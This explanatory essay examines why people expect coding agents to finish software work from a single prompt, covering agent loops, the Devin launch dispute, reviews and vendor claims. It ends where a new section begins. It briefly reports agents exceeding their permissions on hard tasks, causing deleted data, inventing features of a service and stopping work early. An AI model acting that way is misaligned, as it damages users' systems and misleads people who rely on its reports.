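# Why users expect AI agents to finish software tasks in one attempt, and what coding agents deliver

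## What a coding agent does, and what "one-shot" means

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges a software task done. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A person starts the agent with a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, which may ask for a repair to an existing program or for a new one. Makers and early users often demonstrate these agents with a complete program built from one prompt, and programmers then say that the agent "one-shot" the task. Many people who see this come to expect correct, finished software for their own work, with no second prompt and no checking. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends largely on what "one-shot" and "finished" mean, and people use both terms in several ways.

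### The agent's working loop

An agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and controls what text reaches it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a model without tools can only respond with text. With tools, it can search a project, change a file or run a program, and the harness returns each result as more text for the model to work from.

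Suppose a small company charges its subscribers once a month. Its billing program finds the next charge date by adding one to the month, so a customer who joined on 31 January is due to pay on 31 February. That date doesn't exist, so the program crashes. The owner types the prompt "Billing crashes for customers who joined on 31 January, please fix it."

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what OpenAI's harness does with such a message. It adds the message to a longer prompt that already holds standing instructions, a list of tools and a note on which folder the agent is working in. The model responds either with a request to use a tool or with a message to the user. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. For the date bug the exchange might go like this:

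1. The model requests a search for the code that computes charge dates, and the harness returns the name of a file.
2. The model requests the file's contents, which include the line that adds one to the month.
3. The model replaces that line with one that adds 30 days.
4. The model has the harness run the project's tests, small programs that compare the code's results with expected answers. One test fails: 30 days after 31 January is usually 2 March, so the customer pays nothing in February.
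5. The model rewrites the line so that an impossible date falls back to the last day of the month. It runs the tests again and they all pass.
6. The model writes to the owner that it has fixed the billing crash.

Anthropic's documentation gives nearly the same sequence for the request "fix the failing tests". In both products, the loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. At that point, Bolin writes, "From the agent's perspective, its work is complete", but the message could be a question, and nobody outside the loop has confirmed the result yet. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, says that after an ordinary run the agent hands back something "it believes works", and the user checks it by hand and writes the next prompt.

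Users can make the stopping rule stricter. Claude Code has a goal setting that lets the user state a condition, such as a number of tests that must pass. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it isn't met, until the run reaches a limit set by the user. The agent no longer decides when the work is good enough, but the result then depends on how well the condition captures what the user wants. If the owner had asked for every test to pass, step 5 would have satisfied the request.

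### From autocomplete to runs of more than a day

Earlier tools left programmers to put the code together themselves. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of developers working with an agent, describes two kinds, code completion inside the editor and chat assistants that wrote snippets and answered questions. The idea that plain language could replace programming was already circulating. According to Communications of the ACM, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, caused a stir soon after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 by calling English "the hot new programming language". In March 2024 the startup Cognition launched Devin, an agent it presented as a software engineer.

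Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces. He described talking to an AI tool by voice, accepting every change and no longer reading the "diffs", which show the lines an edit adds or removes. He pasted error messages back into the tool without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could easily follow, which he thought was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

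People soon stretched the term to cover any programming with AI. Within weeks Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, insisted that it means only building software with a language model without reviewing the code. A year later Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, found people using it for everything from a weekend hack to disciplined work under human oversight. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, also keeps this narrow sense and proposes "agentic programming" for work in which models write all the code but programmers still review it and care about its structure.

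Agents changed quickly. In October 2025 Karpathy still spoke of a "decade of agents" and called their shortcomings profound. According to The Decoder, Karpathy later concluded that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that December. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model could work on its own for longer than any earlier Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer version took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so a computer can check every step.

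A long run can still produce nothing useful. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) describes letting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work unsupervised over a weekend on a variant of the Python programming language. The model could organise the work as it liked and start other agents to help. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), it had delivered "absolutely nothing of value". This was one trial with an unusually hard goal, and Ronacher calls the same model incredibly impressive at other things. Broader evidence is more favourable. The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI's public Codex project accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, as estimated by three AI models.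 These figures measure contributors' output, but not how many prompts and corrections each change took.

### Three meanings of "one-shot"

Language model researchers were already using "one-shot" for something else. In "one-shot prompting", the user shows the model one worked example, such as the date "31 January 2026" converted to "2026-01-31", and then asks it to convert another date. When people talk about coding, "one-shot" refers to the number of prompts rather than examples, as in the title of a December 2024 post by Willison about building Python tools "with a one-shot prompt".

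Even among programmers, the phrase can carry three separate claims:

- the user sent no follow-up prompt;
- no person edited the code;
- nobody reviewed the result before using it.

Review here means that someone other than the agent that wrote the code checks the code or how it behaves. The agent's own test run in step 5 does not count.

Any of these can be true without the others. The owner of the billing program might send one prompt and then correct a line by hand. Or the owner might leave the code alone and ask a colleague to read it before it goes live. Vibe coding as Karpathy described it involves no review but takes repeated prompts, so it is rarely one-shot in the sense of a single instruction.

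Published accounts of one-shot results seldom say whether they mean no follow-up prompts, no editing or no review. OpenAI's customer story *Playco cut manual fixes 50% prototyping games with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that most of three game prototypes worked "on the first take". The story's main result is 50 percent fewer manual fixes than with the previous model, so people were still making some. In the headline of *I tested ChatGPT's new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, Caswell (2026) promises a website that the writer would "actually use". "One prompt" means that there were no follow-ups, but a reader can easily assume that the website needed no editing or review either.

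Counting a task as one shot also leaves out much of the work. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter's launch-day review, credits the model with deploying and debugging entire systems "in one shot". Debugging means finding and correcting mistakes, so that one shot contains many attempts. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user. When a goal condition is set, a second model supplies the follow-up that a person would otherwise have typed. Claude Code also loads a file of project instructions at the start of every session, along with notes it saved from earlier sessions, so it has both to work from even when the user types a single sentence.

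The wording of the request also varies. In *Two Beliefs About Coding Agents*, Breunig argues that skilled developers write more specific prompts than they realise, and that merely knowing the right terms changes what the model produces. Readers of their success stories rarely see those prompts. Breunig draws on conversations with developers and a look at many prompts, not on measurements, but the point matters to anyone who expects to repeat a result with a vaguer request.

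Kumar and colleagues use "one-shot" even more loosely, for developers who gave the agent a whole issue at once rather than solving it incrementally. "Whole-task delegation" is a clearer name, since the developer may well send corrections afterwards. Incremental delegation means splitting the task into parts and checking each before asking for the next.

### Five standards of "done"

"Finished" is no more precise, since it can mean that software runs, passes its tests, is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept, is safe to deploy, or can be maintained for years. A fix for the date bug can meet one of these standards and fail the next.

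After step 3, the billing program no longer crashed, and anyone watching a demonstration would have seen it show a charge date. The date was wrong, but only a test revealed that.

After step 5 the program passed its tests as well. But the new line calculates each charge date from the previous one, so a customer who joined on 31 January pays on 28 February, then on 28 March, and on the 28th of every month after that. If the company has promised to charge people on the day of the month they joined, or on the last day of a shorter month, the March charge should fall on the 31st. That rule is part of the specification, which is everything the finished software must do, but nobody put it in the prompt, the code or the tests. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which a change can follow the prompt, match the local style and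 pass the available tests, yet still break an unwritten business rule. Someone who knows the business has to notice the mistake. The paper proposes recording the rejected repair and the reason for rejecting it, so that the same mistake can be rejected next time.

Tests can also be weaker than they look, especially when they are submitted with the fix. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up programs. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had any effect.

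Maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, ask for more than passing tests before they merge a change (accept it into the project). METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge agents' changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, and they would have rejected roughly half. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each reason for rejection could apply to the billing fix. The fix might not solve the problem, as with the drifting charge date. It might break other code, if the agent changed a date function that the invoices also use. Or its code might be poor, for instance a long home-made routine in a project that already has a date library.

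A maintainer's acceptance doesn't show that a change works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 of the speed fixes that maintainers had merged, and 18 delivered the gain. Nine showed no significant improvement or made the program slower. The five standards therefore don't strictly build on one another, since a change can meet the third without achieving its purpose.

Whether a program is safe to deploy depends on things outside the code. While the billing program was crashing, staff may have charged the affected customers by hand. If so, the repaired program would find no automatic payment for them on its first night running and charge them again. A maintainer reading the changed lines would see nothing wrong. Willison lists money, passwords and private data among the hazards of unreviewed software, and Fowler considers security perhaps the most serious.

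Maintenance problems may not appear for months. Suppose the agent copied the end-of-month rule into the billing code, the invoices and the reminder emails. Everything works until the company introduces quarterly plans and somebody updates only two of the three copies. Fowler warns that badly structured code is hard to change later, even for a language model. Ronacher suspects that training has made this worse by rewarding models heavily for completing long tasks and punishing them little for bad code. This is an outsider's guess, though Ronacher includes samples of awkward code. Buyers also can't judge a project's quality by its appearance. Willison (2026) observes in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that half an hour with an agent now produces a project with a hundred recorded changes, thorough tests and a fine introductory page, and that it looks identical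 to one somebody built with great care.

Not every program has to meet all five standards. Breunig used Claude Code to adapt a browser extension for personal use and runs it almost daily, without knowing whether it works in Chrome or Firefox and with no intention of supporting it for anyone else. For software like this, "it runs" may be enough. Breunig thinks most projects people share online are of this kind, whereas a company that bills customers needs to meet all five standards. When an agent's launch shows a program made from one prompt, the audience usually sees it run, but may also infer that it meets other standards the launch hasn't demonstrated.

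## How demonstrations and early reviews create the impression

A genuine demonstration can still mislead viewers about how an agent would handle their own requests, because the publisher chooses the task, the number of attempts and the result to show. Cognition's launch of Devin in March 2024 is a well-documented example, because outsiders later examined both the video and the product.

### What a successful demonstration leaves out

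Viewers rarely learn how many attempts failed. Suppose an agent completes a certain kind of task 30% of the time, and its maker records eight attempts and publishes the best one. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case at least one succeeds, and the chance of that is

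1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and its maker records eight independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success to show is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. A customer who tries the same task once has a 70% chance of failing.

A success picked this way is also weak evidence that an agent is good. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but the weaker agent would do so 94% of the time. A viewer who initially thought the two agents equally likely should now put the chance that this is the better one at just over 51%. If the maker had announced a single attempt in advance and shown it whatever happened, a success would have raised that chance to 75%.

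Repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't independent, because whatever made the agent fail once will probably make it fail again. In the extreme case, an agent always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, so eight attempts at one randomly chosen task have only a 30% chance of producing at least one success. If the maker of the demonstration tries eight different tasks instead, that chance goes back up to 94%. Choosing the task can therefore help a demonstration as much as retrying it.

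It is also easier to give an impressive demonstration in an empty folder than in an existing codebase. A new project has no customers, stored data or older code for the agent to damage. Nobody has yet decided what the program must do, so almost anything that runs and looks good can count as correct.

Security and ease of maintenance are hard to see on a screen. A two-minute video of the billing program could show a subscriber's next charge date, but it would end before anyone tried to steal the customer list or change the code.

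A careful viewer can allow for some of the selection in demonstrations. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On Devin*, assumed by default that all demonstrations were "supremely cherry-picked" and still concluded that Devin was a large advance on earlier agents. Even a selected success proves that the agent can do the task at least once, which was noteworthy in early 2024.

### The Devin launch and the Upwork video

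Wu (2024), Cognition's chief executive, introduced Devin on 12 March 2024 in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. He gave seven short examples but did not say how many attempts they took. Under the heading "Devin can build and deploy apps end to end", Devin built a website for the Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live and die on a grid. According to the caption, Devin "incrementally adds features requested by the user", so somebody was sending follow-up prompts. In another example, Devin took on a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Wu wrote that Cognition had also tried Devin on "real jobs on Upwork" and that it had managed those too. The post also described Devin as a teammate that could complete tasks independently "for you to review".

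Wu also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues it attempted on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects. The best earlier system had resolved 1.96% without help. Three days later, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explained the figure. Devin received one standard prompt per issue, no further input from a user and at most 45 minutes, and it resolved 79 of 570 issues. The figure was therefore a one-shot rate, and one prompt was not enough for about six issues in seven. Some failures came close. One issue required adding an option to a library's datasets, and Devin changed several of them correctly but missed two. When Cognition also supplied the tests that the finished change had to pass, Devin resolved 23% of a sample of 100 issues.

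These numbers were public, but the Upwork job made a simpler story. Newser's *AI Is Coming for This Job Next* reported as fact that Devin had completed a paid task on the site. The Information reported in April 2024 that people on X and Reddit had declared software engineering dead as a career. In *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, Gergely Orosz (2024) thought the press was overreaching, given that Devin solved only about one issue in seven. Orosz also noticed that Devin hadn't worked on Cognition's own website. Orosz suggested that Cognition's message was bold because a startup offering another coding assistant would have struggled to get noticed when Microsoft's GitHub Copilot already had more than 1.3 million paying developers.

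In April the software developer Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the Upwork video frame by frame. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* describes the main discrepancy between the client's request and Devin's work. The client wanted to run existing computer-vision models and asked for detailed instructions for running them on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence of the request, which didn't mention instructions, and told it to "figure it out". Devin wrote and debugged code to run a model and compiled a report, which was not what the client had asked for.

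Some of the debugging was also less impressive than it looked. Devin found and fixed an error in a file that it had created itself and that wasn't part of the client's project. The words "road damage" were visible in the Upwork search box, which led Devansh, a machine learning engineer, to conclude that Cognition had looked for a job that suited its agent. 80 Level's writer pointed out that companies often choose examples for promotional material, but viewers need to know that the example was chosen.

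According to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*, Brown did the client's actual job in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it and failed. The charge against Cognition, which Santo (2024) read out on the podcast Changelog News, was that "The company lied about what Devin could do in the video description". Devin had really done the work shown on screen, but the accompanying text presented it as a completed freelance job.

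Cognition's team "jumped in to clarify", according to a company profile by Turing Post, an AI industry newsletter. Some people who had used Devin also defended it. A week before Brown's video drew wide attention, the developer Shawn Wang, known as swyx, urged people on X to "ignore everyone who hasn't used it". Wang had published an iPhone app with Devin's help. He found Devin slow, expensive and bad at design, but still the best coding agent available. He later joined Cognition.

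Two months after the dispute, Wu gave a conference talk, *The Making of Devin* (2024), with a demonstration that included the corrections. Wu asked Devin for a game in which players match the speakers' names to their photographs. The first version was "close, but not quite there", because each photograph had the speaker's name on it. Wu conceded that the request may not have been precise enough, then asked Devin to hide the names, restyle a button and add a score for consecutive correct answers. Someone who saw only the final website could easily have thought it came from one prompt. Wu also compared agents to "enthusiastic interns", a more modest description than "the first AI software engineer".

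### What happened when other people used Devin

The staff of Answer.AI, an independent research lab, spent a month giving Devin tasks from their own work. As Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, reported, 3 of the 20 tasks succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive. Sorted by the type of work, their results were:

| Type of task | Tasks | Succeeded | Failed | Inconclusive |
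|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Both coding successes were new projects, and none of the nine tasks that involved existing code succeeded. That fits the idea that agents look more capable when they start from scratch, but the numbers are too small to prove it. If the two successes were distributed at random among these 17 tasks, both would be new projects about one time in five.

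The two coding successes came first. Devin copied data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet, and it built a tracker for the positions of planets while the user sent messages from a phone. Later tasks that seemed just as easy failed, and the team found no way to predict which would work. The research task was a success only by a generous standard. The code for a chat bot wasn't entirely correct, but the tester had only wanted a general idea of how to build one.

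Several failures would have looked fine in a short video. Devin produced a page with a custom colour theme, and the link "looked good". When the tester tried to modify the theme, nothing changed, because the colours on the screen came from the default settings. Devin also spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way the hosting service doesn't support, and it made up features of the service. One team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

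A smaller test gave a similar result. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes how an engineer at Liquid AI spent $212 on ten tasks for a chat application. One succeeded fully and another partly. The full success was the simplest task, and the engineer accepted Devin's change after leaving some review comments. Four months later the same engineer was paying $500 a month to use Devin on personal projects too. *Thoughts on Devin After Four Months* (2025) compares using it to having three to five interns, limited by how much of their work one person can finish. Devin still struggled with routine jobs such as upgrading a code-checking tool.

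These tests used an early version of Devin. In *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025), Cognition reported that users had merged 67% of Devin's proposed changes, up from 34% a year earlier. It attributed part of the improvement to a better understanding of large codebases. These are the company's own figures, and customers may also have learned to give Devin more suitable work. Cognition wrote that Devin couldn't complete an ambiguous project on its own judgement and usually did worse when users added instructions after it had started, so engineers had to define the task well at the outset. Despite these limits, Cognition reported annualised revenue of $492 million by May 2026, according to Turing Post.

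### Reviews by people with early access

AI companies also let selected outsiders try a model before its release, and some of these testers publish reviews on launch day. These reviews are more credible than a company's own video because the reviewer chooses the tasks and can report failures. But the reviewers are unusually skilled users who have tried the model only briefly, and they tend to present their most striking results first.

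When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, seven people at Every, a media and software company, had been using it for about a week. Every's *Claude Fable 5 Is the Best Coding Model in the World* opens with three projects, each made from "a one-shot prompt". One was a phone app that plays a cleaned-up recording of a 2007 philosophy lecture and highlights each sentence of the transcript as the speaker reaches it. Another was a walkable 3D version of the infinite library in a story by Jorge Luis Borges. The third was an analysis of subscriber surveys and web traffic that included a proposal for an experiment nobody on the team had thought of. Fable 5 scored 91 out of 100 on Every's engineering test, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 4.8.

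The subtitle of the same review calls the model "A warp drive for power users—but overpowered for everyone else." The most experienced testers found that it transformed their hardest tasks, while less experienced ones struggled to find a use for it. The reviewers advise readers to hand over a complete, well-framed assignment and "review the output carefully". They used "one-shot" to mean that a project needed one prompt, plainly not that its output needed no checking. But the review opens with the three projects and puts the advice near the bottom, after detailed results that are behind a paywall. Someone who reads only the opening learns about the single prompt but not about the skill or checking involved. Later that month, in *How to Get the Most Out of Fable 5*, Every said more directly that checking whether the result works becomes more important as people delegate more to the model.

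*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) shows how much the outcome can depend on the request. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026 and asked it for the most impressive demonstration it could make for readers on launch day. In one attempt, with no feedback, it produced a video that Mollick judged to be at the level of a human expert making a film with code alone. The request let Fable choose something it could do well, and Mollick had no particular video in mind to compare the result with.

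In a harder test, Mollick asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, although there seemed to be no public instructions for doing so. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps, figured out how the lights, knob and joystick worked, and wrote six playable games on its first try. Mollick used a single prompt and could check the result by playing the games.

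A website about a literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 took more work. Mollick had asked for something fun that would teach people about poetry. Fable's first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests. The second was a children's game in which visitors rang bells, so Mollick sent more feedback. Fable also interpreted the poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. Each fix took minutes, but Fable "did not notice any of these problems itself". Mollick found no major errors in the finished site, and wasn't sure whether the earlier problems came from a difference in taste, an incomplete request or a weakness of the model. Software that works and contains no factual mistakes can still be wrong for the person who asked for it.

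Reviewers with early access are sometimes critical. A month after the Fable review, Shipper and Parrott (2026) complained in *Claude Opus 5 Is Brilliant in Flashes, Frustrating in Practice* that another new Anthropic model argued with instructions and stopped before finishing the work. Kate Lee, who edits Every's newsletter, described how the team had tested it with Anthropic's staff while "release candidates changed". Reviewers who test this way base part of their opinion on versions that customers never use.

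A short trial can also make a model look worse than it is. In Every's *How Anthropic Uses Claude Fable 5 With Mike Krieger*, Krieger, of Anthropic, said that useful first impressions take a couple of weeks to form. He said people who kept using earlier models realised they hadn't been asking for enough.

### Do demonstrations cause the expectation?

No experiment seems to have tested whether watching a demonstration of a coding agent makes people expect finished work from a single prompt. Researchers could show some developers a successful run and show others the same run along with the number of failed attempts, then ask everyone to predict how the agent would do on a task from their own work. Asking again after the developers had used the agent for a few days would separate the influence of the demonstration from that of experience.

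The available evidence is testimony. Husain and colleagues found the early demonstrations "compelling" and thought that Devin could transform their work if it delivered even half of what Cognition had promised. They expected new projects to be its "sweet spot" because of Cognition's Upwork video and their own early successes. The video therefore helped shape one expert team's expectations, but we can't tell from their account how much. The tester who ran the spreadsheet task was "quite excited" after seeing Devin do exactly what was wanted, which suggests that personal success mattered at least as much as the video.

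Brown also blamed the Upwork claim, and the people who repeated it, for convincing many non-technical people that AI might soon replace programmers. This is one critic's impression, and that belief differs from expecting an agent to finish one's own task without review. Unsigned notes by Brevis Research put the launch video at about 31.4 million views on X, but those views may include sceptics and people who scrolled past, so the figure doesn't show how many people the video convinced.

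Other users' posts could create the same impression even without demonstrations. Suppose a thousand people each try an agent once and it succeeds 15% of the time, the rate Answer.AI found for Devin. About 150 of them will have a success to share. If most of the others post nothing, a reader will see mostly successes, even though nobody retried a task or lied about a result. Husain and colleagues saw something similar before they tested Devin, when Twitter was full of enthusiasm for it but had few detailed accounts from people who had used it.

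Managers may also create this impression, since they can set expectations for staff who never watched a launch video. According to Cognition's 2025 review, its customer Litera gave every engineering manager a "team of Devins". That shows managers adopting the tool, but not what they or their staff expected from it.

A user's own first successes may be the hardest evidence to discount, because the user saw them happen, but they can be as unrepresentative as a launch video. Answer.AI's first two tasks both succeeded, which would happen only about 2% of the time if each task had a 15% chance of success. The team may have been lucky, but more likely those two tasks were easier than most of the later ones. People trying a new tool often start with something small and self-contained, then use the result to judge how well the tool will handle harder work.

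## What product announcements and their documentation actually claim

In their newest headlines, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly advertise agents that work on hard problems and run unattended for long periods, and seldom promise that an agent will finish a task from one prompt. They also publish the agents' limits and tell users to check results, but often in footnotes, user guides and terms of service, which a buyer can easily miss.

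### From "a single prompt" to "your hardest problems"

Google explicitly made the one-prompt promise for an earlier model, telling developers in *Start building with Gemini 3* that it could turn a high-level idea into "a fully interactive app with a single prompt". An interactive app responds when people use it, which is close to the lowest standard of "done", that the software runs. The billing program could be fully interactive and still charge customers on the wrong day.

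Google launched Antigravity, a coding platform, at about the same time. Fortune (2025) described its agents as planning and carrying out software tasks "while validating their own code". Someone who reads both claims may conclude that nobody needs to check the app, even though the billing agent also validated its own code and its tests missed a rule that nobody had written down.

A year later, the emphasis had shifted to hard problems and long tasks. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced Google's next model as one for "real-world coding". When it became generally available two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu's headline was "Built to solve your hardest problems". *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) then advertised "long horizon capabilities", meaning that the model can keep working through a task with many steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the larger model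 for "your hardest projects", and Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the model as one for "the hardest knowledge work and coding problems".

A model built for the hardest problems often has no trouble with an ordinary one, as a reader might reasonably expect. But the agent got the date bug wrong even though it was an easy programming problem. A more capable model may ask about unwritten rules or find them in other files, but it can't follow a rule it has no way of discovering.

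Claims about long tasks are also easy to misread. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it claimed that the model's lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. That could be true even if the model is less reliable on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose an older model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 5% of week-long ones, while a new model completes 95% and 25%. The new model's lead grows from 5 percentage points to 20, but it still fails three of every four week-long tasks.

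### What the main claims specify

Below the headlines, companies make narrower claims, some with evidence. In its launch post *GPT-6 Astra: A new generation of intelligence*, OpenAI told users "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It supported this with a test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

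The result matters to anyone who leaves an agent alone with a company's systems, but it doesn't show that the agent's work is correct. An agent can stay inside a billing program's folder and still write the wrong charge date. OpenAI's post includes other evidence about quality, but a reader who remembers only "delegate with greater confidence" may think this result also shows that the work is correct.

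A week later, in *GPT-6 Astra: The next generation in intelligence for work*, OpenAI told businesses that the model completes tasks with "fewer retries". The phrase implies that retries still happen, but doesn't specify how many. OpenAI also reported that, on its own safety test, Astra produced unintended outcomes, such as deleted data or a dashboard shared too widely, 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A business deciding how closely to supervise an agent needs to know the actual rates, because a fall from 50% to 5.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.11% are both reductions of 89%.

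The table lists six claims, with any details given in the same sentence or its immediate context. A dash marks a detail missing there, although the company may give it elsewhere.

| Claim | Task | Attempts | Human help | Who checked | What counts as done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3: "a fully interactive app with a single prompt" | An app from a "high-level idea" | One prompt, number of tries unknown | None after the prompt | – | The app runs and responds |
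| Kavukcuoglu, Gemini 4: "Built to solve your hardest problems" | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2: "tests its own work as it goes" | Large, loosely defined problems, sometimes across several codebases | – | – | The agent | The agent's own tests |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2: "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" | Moving existing software to a new language or system | – | The model "helped our engineers" | – | The engineers completed the migration |
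| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: "delegate tasks with greater confidence" | Difficult or impossible tasks with a set scope | – | – | OpenAI | The agent stayed within its permissions |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: "fewer retries" | Business tasks in general | Fewer than before | – | OpenAI | – |

Only the Gemini 3 claim mentions the number of prompts. The claim about migrations is the most impressive for anyone with an existing codebase, but Anthropic carefully says that its engineers completed the migrations with the model's help, which may have involved a great deal of review. Anthropic also described an operating system that its agents built in about eight days, a project large enough to discuss separately.

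None of these sentences contains a promise that the user can skip review. Anthropic comes closest when it claims on the product page that Fable 5.2 "questions and verifies its own work". A programmer will probably take this to mean that the agent runs tests and looks for mistakes before it stops, but someone who has never worked on software might think that somebody has already checked the work.

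### What the score tables and footnotes add

On the Fable 5.2 product page, Anthropic says the model "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences". The table below that sentence supports the coding claim with a record score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from Cognition. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. The test's grading method determines what the score implies about finished work, but the table gives readers no reason to expect correct code on the first attempt.

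According to the footnotes, Anthropic ran most of the tests at each model's highest available "effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks before and between actions. On FrontierCode, it used "xhigh" for Fable 5.2, one level below the maximum, and it lists Gemini 4 Carbon's result at medium effort. Customers using Anthropic's API get "high" by default.

The gap between the advertised model and the one people use is probably small. Anthropic reports in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, its guide for developers, that the xhigh setting raised scores only slightly on its internal coding tests and used many more tokens. Most of the capability is already available at high. However, moving from medium to high made a difference on most of the tests Anthropic tracks, and the company suggests medium for interactive coding.

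Another footnote affects people who work on security. Anthropic's safeguards send many cybersecurity requests to an older model, usually Opus 4.8, so a customer who chooses Fable 5.2 and asks about a vulnerability may get an answer from a less capable model. OpenAI drew attention to this when it compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI reported that its own model scored 5.5 points higher at 5% of the cost, and noted that Fable's results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Including those tasks could widen or narrow the lead.

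Companies publish some results that go against them. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores below Gemini 4 Carbon on automating business workflows (51.4% to 53.9%) and below the cheaper Opus 5.5 on one of two measures of office work. On the same page, Anthropic recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding, which makes it hard to accuse the company of overselling its most expensive model.

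### Customer quotations and press headlines

Customer quotations are easier to remember than scores because they use ordinary language, but they are harder to check. OpenAI quotes Silas Alberti of Cognition, who reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved state-of-the-art performance on the company's "internal testing benchmark". Alberti also says that its videos of software tests are easier to follow and its reports are clearer. Cognition was about to offer the model inside Devin, so it had a commercial interest in the launch going well. Its earlier announcement of Devin had also used a few selected examples to support a much larger claim.

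In another quotation on the page, Serena Ge of the startup Datacurve cites a record 74% on a coding test called DeepSWE and predicts "a noticeable impact" on real software engineering. Neither customer says how many prompts a task took or whether anyone used the resulting code without reading it. The clear report or video Alberti describes would make review easier by helping a person see what the agent tested.

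News outlets then choose which parts to repeat. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* opens its headline with praise for Fable 5.2 without naming the speaker, and adds that the model has "already built an operating system from scratch". A staff-level engineer is one of a company's more senior programmers. The comparison may honestly describe how the model feels to use, but even a senior engineer's code is normally reviewed.

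An article's subtitle can make a broader claim than its summary. Outlook Respawn's *Claude Fable 5 Brings Mythos AI to Public Users* (2026) says in its subtitle that the model generates "games, software, and research projects from a single prompt". According to its summary, researchers had used one prompt to make playable games and detailed maps. A reader who saw only the subtitle in a news feed would get the broader claim.

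Press coverage includes some caveats, and it can also make a product sound worse than it is. In *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, Deutscher (2026) repeated the advice that Opus 5.5 is more efficient for day-to-day work and put the model's improvement on two coding tests at "more than 13%". Anthropic's table shows scores rising from 32.4% to 49.1% and from 56.3% to 69.9%. These are gains of 16.7 and 13.6 percentage points, or about 52% and 24% relative to the older scores, so the article understated the improvements.

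Critics of AI marketing are right that headlines spread more easily than footnotes, but these examples are too few to show how often caveats get lost. The vendors' specific claims are mostly narrower than the coverage, and vendors can't control the subtitles editors write. They do choose their own headlines, though, and "your hardest problems" gives editors few specifics to report.

### Where vendors tell users to check

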